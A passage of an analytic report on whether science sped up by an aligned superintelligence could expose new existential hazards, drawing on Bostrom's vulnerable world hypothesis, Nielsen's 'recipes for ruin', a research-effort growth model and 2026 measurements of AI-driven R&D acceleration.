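# Superintelligent science as a source of new existential hazards

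## The question, and the picture of inventions drawn from an urn

A superintelligence is an AI that far outperforms the best humans at almost all cognitive work, including scientific research. It is aligned if it reliably pursues what its principals (the people or institutions it acts for) intend or, in a more demanding sense, what is good for humanity. The two senses conflict when the principals want something harmful. For example, an AI aligned with a group of generals would design a weapon they asked for, even if an AI aligned with humanity presumably would not.

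Most writing about the dangers of superintelligence concerns superintelligence that escapes human control. But even if alignment succeeds, the AI's research might still uncover dangerous facts about how the world works, and people could act on them. The worst result would be an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's future potential. In this report, a protector is an aligned superintelligence tasked with preventing such catastrophes. The question is whether science at the speed of a superintelligence would make new dangers possible before even a protector could put defences in place.

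The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the hopeful view in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). He pointed out that a superintelligence could help humanity reduce or eliminate other existential risks, such as advanced nanotechnology in the hands of terrorists or armies at war. If nanotechnology arrives first, humanity has to survive both it and the later arrival of superintelligence. If superintelligence arrives first and goes well, humanity may never face the nanotechnology risk, or many others. Bostrom concluded that building superintelligence as soon as possible, with great care, seemed to minimize the total risk.

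That reasoning treats the other risks as a fixed set that a superintelligence can eliminate one by one. But in the same paper, Bostrom expected the first superintelligence to quickly develop every technology that people can now foresee, plus many more "of which we are as yet clueless". The foreseeable ones he listed include weapons capable of disarming a nuclear power and space probes that reproduce themselves. So new risks may appear while the superintelligence is eliminating the existing ones.

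The physicist Michael Nielsen's central argument in *ASI existential risk* (2025) is that an artificial superintelligence (ASI) that speeds up science could rapidly uncover "recipes for ruin" that would otherwise have taken centuries to find, or that nobody would ever have found. His earlier *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023) describes such a recipe as something simple, easy to carry out, immensely destructive and nearly impossible to govern, which could end humanity or at least do catastrophic damage to the world. Nielsen accepts that this is a worry about scientific ingenuity in general and has little to do with AI. He thinks the danger is already latent in nature, and that superintelligence would lead us to it sooner.

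Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, shares a version of the concern. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he expects that even if society deals with rogue AI, misuse and the other risks he discusses, a century of progress squeezed into a decade will bring problems that "may come at us fast". His examples, which include radical changes to human biology and people who let an AI direct their every move, are milder than Nielsen's. He hopes that AI will anticipate and prevent such problems, but adds that nothing guarantees it.

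In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue against the view that everything depends on alignment. On that view, humanity either fails to align AI and permanently loses control, or succeeds and uses aligned AI to solve all its other problems. They reply that aligned superintelligence could solve some of those problems but not all, because some will arrive before it does and some remedies work only if people start on them earlier. These are good reasons to prepare, but it is harder to show that an aligned superintelligence, once running, would fail to protect against a new weapon, and these reasons don't show that.

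The two lines of thought are compatible, because a protector could remove every danger anyone can name today and still hasten one that nobody has thought of. Much therefore depends on what remains undiscovered, and the standard picture of that comes from Bostrom.

### The urn and "easy nukes"

Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares human creativity to drawing balls from a giant urn. Each ball is a possible idea, discovery or invention, and he uses "technology" broadly enough to cover ideologies and ways of organizing people. White balls are beneficial. Gray balls are moderately harmful or bring both benefits and harms. A black ball is a technology that, invariably or by default, destroys the civilization that invents it. Humanity can't put a ball back once it has drawn it, because it can't un-invent a technology. So far it has drawn a great many white balls, a fair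 number of gray ones and no black one. Bostrom attributes the absence of a black ball more to luck than to wise policy.

The historical record is slightly more mixed than that. European ships and weapons amounted to a black ball for many indigenous peoples of the Americas and Australia, though those peoples had not invented them. Bostrom also mentions Easter Island and the Ancestral Puebloans of Mesa Verde, who on one account cut down their own forests and then suffered environmental collapse. But no invention has yet destroyed a whole civilization from within.

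As a model of research the urn is crude, and Bostrom amends it himself. In the simple version the colour of each ball comes as a complete surprise. In reality researchers often have clues, so he suggests balls with different textures, where texture correlates with colour. Elastic bands join some of the balls, because one discovery drags others along with it. The urn is long and narrow, since some technologies must come before others. And in place of one careful hand there is a crowd of prospectors, all grabbing at once. A superintelligence would add a vast number of quick hands to that crowd. It might also pick up clues to a ball's colour that humans miss, which is roughly what a protector would need to do. (Bostrom also holds that if research continues, people will eventually reach any black ball in the urn, an assumption close to the technological completion conjecture, on which research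 that never stops eventually yields all important capabilities that physics allows.)

To show what a black ball might look like, Bostrom imagines a different history of the atomic bomb. On 12 September 1933, the physicist Leo Szilard read in the newspaper that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Annoyed, Szilard went for a walk, during which he thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Later work showed that a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very difficult and expensive to make. In Bostrom's counterfactual, which he calls "easy nukes", a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery in the right arrangement would have been enough.

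In this alternative world, Szilard sees at once that the discovery must stay secret. If he asks his colleagues to stop publishing without telling them why, few will listen, but telling them would spread the secret. With Einstein's help he persuades the American government to act. It bans nuclear physics outside a few guarded laboratories and closes university departments, but cannot explain why in public. Some of the dismissed physicists and students guess the reason, and foreign scientists make the same discovery independently.

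A secret shared by many people is likely to get out even if most of them behave well. If each of *n* people who know it has an independent chance *p* of giving it away, the secret survives with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With 500 people and a one per cent chance each, that probability is less than one per cent. These figures are only illustrative, but in general, as the number of people able to act alone increases, the chance that at least one of them acts approaches certainty.

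The other option is to get rid of the ingredients. After nuclear attacks on a few cities, governments might be willing to confiscate glass and batteries, search houses and execute people on the spot for possession. Nihilists, extortionists and people who just want to see what happens would still destroy many cities. Bostrom calls this the optimistic scenario. In the pessimistic one, order collapses, and factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody can build another bomb. Even then, survivors would remember how to make one, or their descendants would rediscover it as soon as they took up physics again.

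We now know that easy nukes of this kind are impossible, but that is limited comfort. The cost of energy was never the obstacle. In his 2023 notes, Nielsen calculates that the energy in a one-kiloton explosion would cost about $50,000 if bought as wholesale electricity at about five cents per kilowatt-hour. The B83, an American thermonuclear bomb, cost about $8,000 per kiloton in 2023 dollars, including research and testing. Nuclear weapons are scarce because one class of material is difficult to make, a fact about nature that nobody in 1933 could have counted on.

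### The hypothesis

The vulnerable world hypothesis is, informally, the claim that the urn holds at least one black ball. In Bostrom's exact version, if technological development continues, humanity will at some point attain a set of capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world has moved far enough out of the "semi-anarchic default condition". He uses that phrase for a world order with three features, all of which the present world has.

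1. *Limited capacity for preventive policing.* States lack surveillance and interception reliable enough to make it virtually impossible for individuals or small groups to carry out illegal acts, even acts that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes.
2. *Limited capacity for global governance.* No reliable mechanism exists for solving global coordination problems, especially where states see vital security interests at stake.
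3. *Diverse motivations.* A large population of people and states has the usual wide range of human motives. Many of these actors care a good deal about money, power, status or comfort. A few would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves, and Bostrom names these few "the apocalyptic residual".

The word "default" limits the hypothesis to what happens if technology advances while the world's governance stays as it is. Even if the hypothesis is true, humanity could survive by changing that governance in time. A protector with enough reach might be one such change, since it could supply the policing and coordination that states lack.

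### Four types of vulnerability

Bostrom sorts vulnerabilities by what would lead people to cause the damage. Easy nukes are his model of Type 1, in which some technology is so destructive and so easy to use that, under the semi-anarchic default condition, people in the apocalyptic residual are extremely likely to cause devastation. The harder a technology is to use, the more destructive it must be to qualify. Bostrom imagines a team of five semi-skilled people who need a year to build one bulky bomb of a few kilotons. Most cities would probably escape, and this might not count as a civilizational vulnerability. If the same team could instead spend the year making a biological agent that kills billions from a single release, civilization would probably last only a few years.

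The easier technologies become dangerous because so many people could use them. In the easy-nukes world, no single person can destroy civilization, but hundreds of people can each destroy a city without coordinating. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to an apocalyptic residual that no punishment would deter. In a population of eight billion, that would be over 8,000 people.

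Even if making people nicer halved the apocalyptic residual, Bostrom estimates that Type-1 risk would fall by only 5 or 10 per cent. If a new technology lets an average person kill at least a million people, it may be about as likely that the true figure is ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone. The number of willing killers that devastation requires is therefore also uncertain across several powers of ten. Halving the number of willing killers makes a difference only if the number required falls between the old total and the new one, a gap of about 0.3 of a power of ten. If the uncertainty is spread evenly over four powers of ten, the chance of this is 0.3 divided by 4, or 7.5 per cent, in the middle of Bostrom's range.

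In Type 2a, at some level of technology, powerful actors can do civilization-devastating harm and, in the default condition, have incentives to do it, even without unusual motives. The example is "safe first strike". In the actual Cold War, the two superpowers had 70,000 nuclear warheads between them at the peak in 1986, but from the mid-1960s each could be fairly sure of hitting back after an attack, largely because missile submarines were so hard to find. Many strategists credit this with keeping the standoff stable. In the hypothetical version, submarines are easy to track, a nuclear explosion disables other warheads over a much wider radius, and nobody can detect a missile launch in time to respond. Whichever side strikes first destroys the other and survives more or less intact, or believes it will. Two governments with no wish for war could each attack out of fear that the other was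 about to.

Bostrom adds in a note that a race to build superintelligence could be a Type-2a vulnerability. A leading developer might have to choose between launching an AI before it is safe and losing the lead to a more reckless rival.

In Type 2b, no single actor can do much harm, but very many actors each have an incentive to do something slightly damaging, and the combined damage devastates civilization. In the example, "worse global warming", the climate is several times more sensitive to greenhouse gases than it really is, so ordinary driving, farming and manufacturing lead to 15 or 20 degrees of warming instead of the usual forecast of about three. Bostrom also considers an act that saves each person who does it some fraction of a year's income, but ruins civilization if half of humanity does it. He suspects that a saving of less than one per cent would be enough to tempt half the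 world.

In Type 0, a technology carries a hidden risk, and discovering it leads by default to devastation that nobody intended. This can happen through bad luck alone, without bad motives or incentives. Bostrom draws on two real calculations. In 1942 Edward Teller, one of the physicists on the American bomb project, worried that a nuclear explosion might be hot enough to set off a self-sustaining reaction in the air or the oceans. His colleagues calculated that it would not, and the first test in 1945 confirmed this. In 1954 American scientists predicted that a thermonuclear device, in the test called Castle Bravo, would yield 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8, but it yielded 15. They had wrongly assumed that one of the two lithium isotopes in the bomb would contribute nothing. If the mistake had been in the first calculation instead, the 1945 test might have ended life on land.

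Bostrom doesn't think this alternative history, which he calls "Castle Bravissimo", is a clear case of Type 0. Suppose the physicists had found a one per cent chance of igniting the atmosphere, and had needed another ten years of study to settle the matter. They might well have gone ahead for fear that Germany would get the bomb first. Rivalry would then have contributed to the disaster as much as error did, which makes it partly Type 2a. In a true Type 0, well-coordinated and responsible people would mistakenly judge that a technology's benefits outweigh its harms, and go ahead. His clearer example is "surprising strangelets", in which a physics experiment sets off a process that converts the Earth into an exotic form of matter. Physicists consider this extremely unlikely.

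The types pose different problems for a protector. Type 0 could arise inside its own research programme, because good intentions don't protect against a hidden risk. Type 1 depends on who else obtains the results. For Types 2a and 2b, a protector's knowledge would not be enough, since the people involved may fully understand the danger and still do the damaging thing.

### How a vulnerability opens and closes

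The easy-nukes vulnerability begins when somebody discovers the easy method, and ends if a later technology makes it reasonably affordable to keep nuclear explosions from doing unacceptable damage. It can also end if civilization regresses so far that nobody can produce the explosions any more, although even this may not end it if enough finished bombs remain. If no protective technology is possible and civilization never regresses that far, the world is permanently vulnerable. Bostrom thinks such protection against nuclear weapons may be impossible.

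The world can be stabilized without closing a vulnerability. The dangerous capability remains and no shield against it exists, but civilization has moved far enough from the semi-anarchic default condition that nobody uses the capability to cause a catastrophe. Bostrom sees limited promise in restricting technology or changing people's motives. For general protection he looks to extremely effective policing within states and effective governance between them. He estimates that if watching one person continuously cost about $140 a year, watching everyone would cost less than one per cent of world output. He accepts that a tyrant could use such a system, and leaves open whether building one would be worth it.

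A protector has to hold the danger off until a technical defence is ready, or indefinitely if no such defence is possible.

### Devastation and existential catastrophe

Bostrom defines "devastation" in the hypothesis as the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in global GDP of more than 50 per cent that lasts over a decade. The two world wars and the Spanish flu together killed less than half that share of humanity, and the Great Depression cut world output by an estimated 15 per cent or less. Humanity could recover from losses at this threshold. Bostrom set it fairly low because he wanted to know when drastic measures such as mass surveillance would be justified, and the death of a billion people is surely enough for that purpose.

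He also describes a stricter version, the existential-risk vulnerable world hypothesis, on which some level of technology leads by default to an existential catastrophe. This is the version that matters for a protector, and it differs widely from the first. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) illustrates the difference with a comparison from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who considered peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people, and one that kills everyone. Most people see a larger difference between peace and the first war, but Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater, because the Earth may stay habitable for another billion years and extinction would prevent all the history that could have happened in that time.

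Extinction is only one of four kinds of existential catastrophe in that paper. In permanent stagnation, humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity, the state in which its capabilities are close to the most that is feasible. In flawed realization, humanity reaches maturity, but in a way that is dismal and beyond repair. In subsequent ruination, it reaches maturity with good prospects and then loses them.

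Easy nukes would certainly devastate civilization, but scattered people would probably survive, so the case for calling them existential under the stricter standard depends on what happens afterwards. One form of permanent stagnation is an endless cycle of collapse and recovery. Bostrom says such a cycle needs a cause that is strong enough to bring down global civilization, too weak to kill everyone, and able to recur each time people rebuild. Unlike a single disaster that kills 15 per cent of humanity and then passes, a simple recipe for a city-destroying bomb fits that description rather well, because survivors could remember it or their descendants could rediscover it.

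Permanently ending all research would guard against every black ball, but the classification also counts permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe. A protector therefore has to let at least enough science continue to avoid stagnation.

### How vulnerable is the world?

Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question and says only that, on the available evidence, nobody should be confident that it is false. It is hard to see what evidence could settle the question, because the hypothesis covers all the technologies that continued research might reach. The technologies developed so far are a small sample of these, drawn from the ones that were easiest to reach.

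Nielsen sees some force in the argument that if an easy process could wreck the planet, chance would have set it off during the Earth's billions of years. Nielsen's objection is that random events have tried only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of matter. Researchers, by contrast, use what they understand to go straight to unusual arrangements, and a superintelligence would do so far better than they can. The argument from chance is therefore least reassuring about inventions.

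Nielsen also imagines a planet whose inhabitants don't know they are in danger. Its atmosphere is carbon dioxide, which puts out ordinary fires, and its sands are grains of magnesium coated in a thin layer of oxide. Nobody there has ever seen a fire. But magnesium burns hot enough to take oxygen from carbon dioxide, so a little pure oxygen and an intense spark might start a fire that spreads from dune to dune across the planet. Nielsen hasn't done the detailed calculations. He uses the planet only to illustrate how the inhabitants' main protection is their ignorance of chemistry, which a scientific revolution would remove.

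Nielsen proposes a "Friendly World Hypothesis" as a rough opposite to Bostrom's claim. It holds that humanity is extremely unlikely ever to acquire capabilities that make the end of civilization nearly inevitable, even if institutions stay as they are. He thinks most people who work in science and technology assume this without having examined it. Neither hypothesis covers a technology that gives civilization a one-in-three chance of ending, which few people would call acceptable.

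For that reason Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, asks how vulnerable the world is instead of asking a yes-or-no question. The answer changes over time. In 1900 the great powers could cause enormous mayhem but could not threaten human extinction. By 1960 they plausibly could, though maintaining the threat took a sizeable share of the world's resources. By 2026, in his judgement, bioengineering had put world-changing destruction plausibly within reach of much smaller actors at much lower cost. The answer also depends on more than physics. Whether a germ can cause a pandemic depends on the immune systems it meets, and a fire does less harm in a city with hydrants and a building code. Protective measures could therefore make the world less vulnerable without changing which discoveries are possible.

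This restatement also covers the more familiar fear that a superintelligence could slip out of human control and destroy its makers. Nielsen thinks this is plausible, but treats it as one special case of a dangerous discovery, in which the recipe for ruin is the superintelligence itself. Solving that case would leave the other dangerous inventions in the urn, which is part of why he thinks alignment is not enough. He notes that every threat known today is the work of "a very slow-moving species". A superintelligence might find the unknown ones ten or a hundred times faster, or more.

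## How much AI could speed up discovery

Nielsen suggests that a superintelligence might find unknown threats ten or a hundred times faster, but he uses these numbers to illustrate a worry and doesn't derive them. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse try to derive a speed from a model that economists use to explain long-run growth. They argue that once AI systems can together do as much research as all human scientists, the world will probably make a century of technological progress in less than a decade.

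### The research-effort model

The model is a single equation:

growth rate of A = α S^λ A^(−β)

A is the level of technology, which economists infer from productivity (how much an economy produces with given amounts of labour and capital). S is research effort, measured as the number of human researchers it would take to do the same work. α is a constant that sets the scale. The exponents λ and β represent two kinds of diminishing returns.

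Economists call the first kind "stepping on toes". Researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work, so doubling their number less than doubles progress. With λ = 0.75, a hundred times the effort makes research only about 32 times as fast (100^0.75). The second kind is "fishing out". People find the easy ideas first, so progress becomes harder as technology advances. With β = 2.4, doubling the technology level cuts the growth from a fixed research effort by a factor of about five (2^2.4).

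MacAskill and Moorhouse take both values from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, which estimated that the effective number of researchers rose about twentyfold between 1930 and 2020 while the pace of progress stayed roughly constant. The value of λ is the less certain of the two, because it is hard to distinguish the effects of duplicated work from those of ideas running out. It may also be too low for AI, because some of the apparent duplication in the historical data may reflect less able people entering research as the profession grew, whereas additional copies of an AI would be as able as the first.

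Fishing out means that research effort must keep growing to hold the pace of progress steady. In a steady state, technology grows at λ/β times the growth rate of research effort. Effort has grown by about 4 per cent a year, so with λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4, technology grows by 1.25 per cent a year. In the model, "a century of progress" is a century of growth at that rate, which multiplies the technology level by about 3.5.

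To fit the same progress into a decade, technology must grow ten times as fast, at 12.5 per cent a year. Because some effort is duplicated, reaching that rate at once takes about 21.5 times the effort (10^(1/0.75)), not ten times. Easy ideas then run out ten times sooner, so staying at that rate for ten years requires effort to grow by a further 40 per cent a year. That multiplies effort by another 29, for a total increase of about 620 times. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that if effort rises smoothly instead of jumping at the start, it has to double roughly every year, or grow about a thousandfold over the decade.

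### What AI could supply

The number of human researchers can't grow like that, but the supply of research done by AI might. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated in 2025 that this supply was growing at least 25-fold a year. A factor of about 10 came from better and more efficiently trained models, and a factor of 2.5 from more hardware to run them.

The conservative case starts when AIs together do as much research as humans. It assumes that by then developers lack the electrical power to make training runs any larger, and that AI doesn't speed up its own improvement. Algorithms still become 2.5 times as efficient each year and the hardware for running models doubles, so research effort grows fivefold a year, or about ten million-fold in a decade. (A later passage puts the low end at ten billion-fold, which doesn't match this case, but nothing important depends on the difference.) In the aggressive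 case, AI speeds up its own improvement, and research effort grows 25-fold a year.

In the paper's numerical estimate, the conservative case raises the technology level about 50-fold in ten years, equivalent to more than 300 years of progress at the old pace. Solving the equation exactly gives about 280 years. It also shows that achieving a century of progress in a decade with smooth growth would require about 2,700 times the effort, instead of a thousand. Neither correction changes the conclusion, since ten million is still far more than 2,700.

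Ten million times the effort would produce only about three centuries of progress because, in the long run, each further tenfold increase adds only about 58 years' worth. For the same reason, a large error in the forecast of AI effort would cause a much smaller error in the estimate of progress. If effort grew only a hundred thousandfold over the decade, the world would still make about 175 years of progress.

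A more serious reservation is that A measures productivity, and a century's worth of productivity growth could bring many dangerous inventions or few. The atomic bomb transformed what governments could destroy but did very little for output per worker. So the model describes how fast people might make discoveries, on average, but doesn't predict how many of those discoveries would be dangerous.

### Laboratories, machines and waiting

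The model so far includes only the thinking involved in research. Research also needs equipment and people or robots to operate it, and some experiments take a long time however clever the experimenter is.

MacAskill and Moorhouse first adjust for this by splitting research effort into cognitive labour C and physical inputs P, so that S = C^γ P^(1−γ). They set γ = 0.7 because labour accounts for about 70 per cent of research spending. If P doesn't grow, the initial jump to ten times the old pace takes about 80 times the cognitive effort, 3.73 times the estimate before this adjustment. To hold that pace, cognitive effort then has to grow about 57 per cent a year instead of 40. Over ten years, it must grow roughly 7,400-fold in total. They allow for 10,000-fold, and growth in the conservative case still exceeds that by a factor of a thousand. With physical inputs frozen, that case would yield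 about 170 years of progress in the decade.

However, this form of the equation favours cognitive labour, because it assumes that thought can substitute for equipment without limit. A ten million-fold increase in cognitive labour would count as an 80,000-fold increase in research effort, even with no extra laboratories. That might be true in theoretical physics, but it is hard to believe in biology, where researchers have to wait for cells to grow.

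Their second adjustment, which they credit to the economist Phil Trammell, lowers the estimated speed-up much more. It assumes that AI researchers first do the tasks that many can share, until almost everything left is a chain of experiments that must happen one after another. Extra researchers then add less and less. The growth rate now depends on the logarithm of S instead of the power S^λ, so each tenfold increase in effort adds about 2.6 percentage points to growth. Multiplying effort by ten million raises growth from 1.5 per cent a year to 19.6 per cent, which is about 13 times as fast. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that the case for a tenfold acceleration then "no longer seems clear", especially since this version ignores fishing out.

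The concession should probably be slightly larger, because growth reaches 19.6 per cent only at the end of the decade, when effort has finished rising. If effort rises steadily, growth averages about 10.6 per cent, which gives roughly 70 years of progress in ten. The aggressive case would still give about 130 years of progress, but fishing out, in which discoveries get harder as the easier ones are used up, would lower both figures.

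MacAskill and Moorhouse nevertheless think a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not. They expect researchers with abundant AI labour to get far more out of each experiment. If laboratory time is scarce, it becomes worth devoting the equivalent of millions of years of human thought to choosing and analysing the best experiments. AI systems can also reanalyse existing data and replace some experiments with simulations. People would have strong reasons to build more laboratories and automate them. An AI might also be better suited to research than a human brain, since it can master many fields at once and work on one problem for thousands of human lifetimes.

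They also point out that the overall pace is an average, so fast fields can make up for slow ones. Even with no progress in medicine or particle physics, enough progress in mathematics, computing and simulation-heavy sciences could add up to a century's worth. That is a fair reply to doubts about the total, but the average is little guide to hazards, because how soon a hazard arrives depends on the pace of its own field.

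Even with these caveats, the model implies a large acceleration once AI matches human researchers. Discovery would proceed at perhaps seven times the old pace even if returns are only logarithmic, before allowing for discoveries becoming harder to find. Whether the speedup reaches tenfold or thirtyfold depends mainly on how well thinking can replace experiments, and the model assumes a value for this.

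### Uneven acceleration

The same paper describes the last century sped up tenfold. If everything that happened between 1925 and 2025 had happened in the decade after 1925, about 200 days would have separated the discovery of nuclear fission from the first test of an atomic bomb.

People don't think or learn ten times faster because machines do, and institutions still run on their usual schedules. This matters because if every process sped up equally, history would take the same course, only faster. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* illustrates the mismatch with another thought experiment, in which the last century's inventions arrive on their real dates but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

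MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to speed up research most in fields where people can make progress by reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics, computer science and computational biology. They expect less acceleration in fields that depend on slow or expensive experiments, such as particle physics and drug development. The bomb would probably have taken longer than 200 days after the discovery of fission, because the Manhattan Project needed enormous factories to make its uranium and plutonium. Smarter physicists could have designed better factories, but building them would still have taken time.

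### What measurements show

Of all fields, mathematics comes closest to needing only thought, and AI has improved at it very quickly. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, Google DeepMind's systems solved four of the six problems with proofs that a computer could check, enough for a silver medal. A year later, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five, enough for gold. AI has since solved open research problems as well. These successes show what is possible when computers can both find and check results without experiments, but they don't establish an average speed for the whole field.

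AI research is an intermediate case. It needs no patients or particle accelerators, but its experiments take time and a great deal of computing power. Companies have measured the effect of AI most closely in this field, but their measurements conflict.

The highest estimate comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a group that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the central figure as 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 2.8, on an index that combines many benchmarks.

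METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, and is confident that faster growth in computing power for training does not explain it. But Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate of the acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers. Outsiders can't properly check METR's judgement, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it contained information that could help competitors.

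If the acceleration compounds, a doubling could lead to a much larger speedup. Cotra (2026) calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that naively extrapolating a compounding acceleration leads to superintelligence within a year. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over that period. But the extrapolation assumes that each generation of AI speeds up the next by enough to keep the process going, and one year of data from one company can't establish that.

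OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, put the work of its coding agents (AI systems that carry out programming and research tasks) at 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour. If an agent's day were as productive as a researcher's, total effort would have risen about fourfold, and with λ = 0.75 research would go almost three times as fast. Agents plainly aren't that productive yet, since more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours still involved at least one human intervention, and high-level planning made up a tiny share of what the agents did.

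OpenAI followed this in November with *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). Between March and October, the agents' success rate without help rose from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). They succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs but 25 per cent of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users. When a process includes both kinds of task, the ones that still need people limit its overall speed. OpenAI expects the least automatable tasks to take up more of its researchers' time, and computing power to become a tighter limit as other obstacles disappear.

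The November charts may show a sign of that limit. In *Grendel1209's Shortform*, the pseudonymous commenter Grendel1209 (2026) reads them as showing that researchers' use of agents rose about 900 per cent after July while the number of experiments per researcher almost levelled off. Grendel1209 takes this as evidence against METR's estimate, because a true doubling at Anthropic should be matched to some extent at a close rival. The suspicion is reasonable, but the number of experiments is a crude measure. Researchers could make faster progress by choosing better experiments without running more of them, as MacAskill and Moorhouse expect.

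Google DeepMind reported the least effect. Google's October safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), reports "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although AI was automating some components of the work, with people still involved. At the end of November, however, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement as a significant factor in its recent gains, in a *Financial Times* interview cited in Faridi's *Google DeepMind Chief Koray Kavukcuoglu Credits Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026).

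The two accounts may conflict less than they seem to. Faridi uses "recursive self-improvement" for any technique by which AI helps improve its successors, and an AI can do that in many small ways without making the whole process much faster. The laboratory also released new models between October and the interview. The October finding deserves more weight because it rests on an assessment of the whole research process, whereas Kavukcuoglu was explaining the company's success to a newspaper.

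None of these companies has measured anything close to a tenfold acceleration. That doesn't refute MacAskill and Moorhouse, because the decade they describe begins only when AI can do almost all the cognitive work of research, which it can't do yet. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch AI, a research organization, gave six models eleven tasks drawn from its own work and concluded that they could not yet automate that work. This may change quickly, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the relevant abilities are also getting harder to measure.

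The experimental sciences face longer waits, above all in drug development. Insilico Medicine used AI to find rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring. In 2025 *Nature Medicine* published the results of a Phase 2a trial in which 71 patients took the drug or a placebo for twelve weeks. A trial that small can't establish that a drug works, so larger and longer ones had to follow. Those trials have to wait for the disease to progress, which better AI can't speed up.

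### Which hazards wait for experiments

The fields that advance fastest will tend to produce new hazards soonest. Software weapons come first, since an attacker can design and test them on a computer. Hazards from physics experiments probably come last. If a danger appears only at energies that no existing machine can reach, somebody has to build a new one, and an AI that had worked through the theory could warn of the danger years before anyone switched the machine on.

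The effect of AI on the development of biological weapons is harder to estimate. Simulation can speed up part of the work, but nobody can yet predict from a computer everything that an organism will do, so some laboratory work remains. The pace of drug development is a poor guide to how much laboratory work is needed, because drug companies spend years showing that their products are safe and effective in patients. Someone who wants to do harm does not have to do this, so harmful uses of biology could arrive well before medical uses of the same discoveries.

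Self-replicating machines and large fleets of autonomous weapons require working hardware as well as designs, so the speed of manufacturing would largely limit progress in these fields. That limit may ease suddenly if robots learn to build factories and more robots.

The physical delays matter because they put time between an idea and its use. The first bomb exploded twelve years after Szilard thought of the chain reaction. A superintelligence might have had the idea decades earlier, but the people who wanted a bomb would still have needed the uranium. In Bostrom's easy-nukes world, building the bomb requires nothing scarce. The more closely a discovery resembles one of Nielsen's recipes for ruin, the less its use depends on anything slow. Experiments might still delay the discovery if nobody could find the recipe by reasoning alone, but once someone had found it, they could use it without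 waiting for a factory to be built.

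## Whether faster discovery means more danger in total

Faster science would bring dangerous inventions sooner, but it might not bring more danger in total. If people would have made the same discoveries anyway, acceleration mostly changes when they happen. An invention that would have threatened the world in 2300 would threaten it in 2060 instead, but may be no more likely to end it.

### The technological completion conjecture

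The idea that people would eventually make the same discoveries is called the technological completion conjecture. In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) conjectures that people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them, unless scientific and technological work effectively ceases. He thinks neglect only delays a capability. If nobody funds the direct route, people may still get there by an indirect one, or better instruments and theories may make the direct route so easy that a tiny effort is enough.

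Bostrom allows that the conjecture could be false. Some capability might be physically possible but too hard to develop with any amount of effort, or people might never develop a technology that is within reach, even though research elsewhere continues. The conjecture also doesn't apply if research stops before it is complete. Even if the conjecture is true, people may obtain a capability without ever using it, so not every black ball would necessarily do damage. Whether one does may depend on the order in which technologies arrive and on the laws and institutions in place when they do.

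Nielsen doubts that progress through the possible inventions is inevitable. He says it might be for simple technologies, but beyond those the number of possible designs explodes, so almost all possible technologies will never exist, however long people explore. He is surely right about designs. A protein of 100 amino acids, drawn from 20 kinds, has about 10^130 possible sequences, while the observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms.

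But Bostrom's conjecture is about capabilities, and chemists can learn to design a protein that blocks a given virus without making most of the possible proteins. Nielsen's point is a stronger objection to a common paraphrase of the conjecture, which drops Bostrom's words "important basic" and covers all technological capabilities that the laws of physics allow. EA Forum's *Technological completion conjecture*, for example, uses this paraphrase.

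Whether slower research would prevent the discovery of a black ball or only delay it depends largely on how many designs would work. Suppose someone could destroy a city with household materials. If thousands of different devices would do it, people who explore widely will probably find one eventually, and slower research only delays this. If only one strange arrangement would do it, people researching slowly might never find it, but a superintelligence that searches far more of the possibilities might. The conjecture is therefore most plausible for broad abilities, such as engineering viruses, and least plausible for the isolated recipes for ruin that worry Nielsen.

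### Risk per discovery and risk per year

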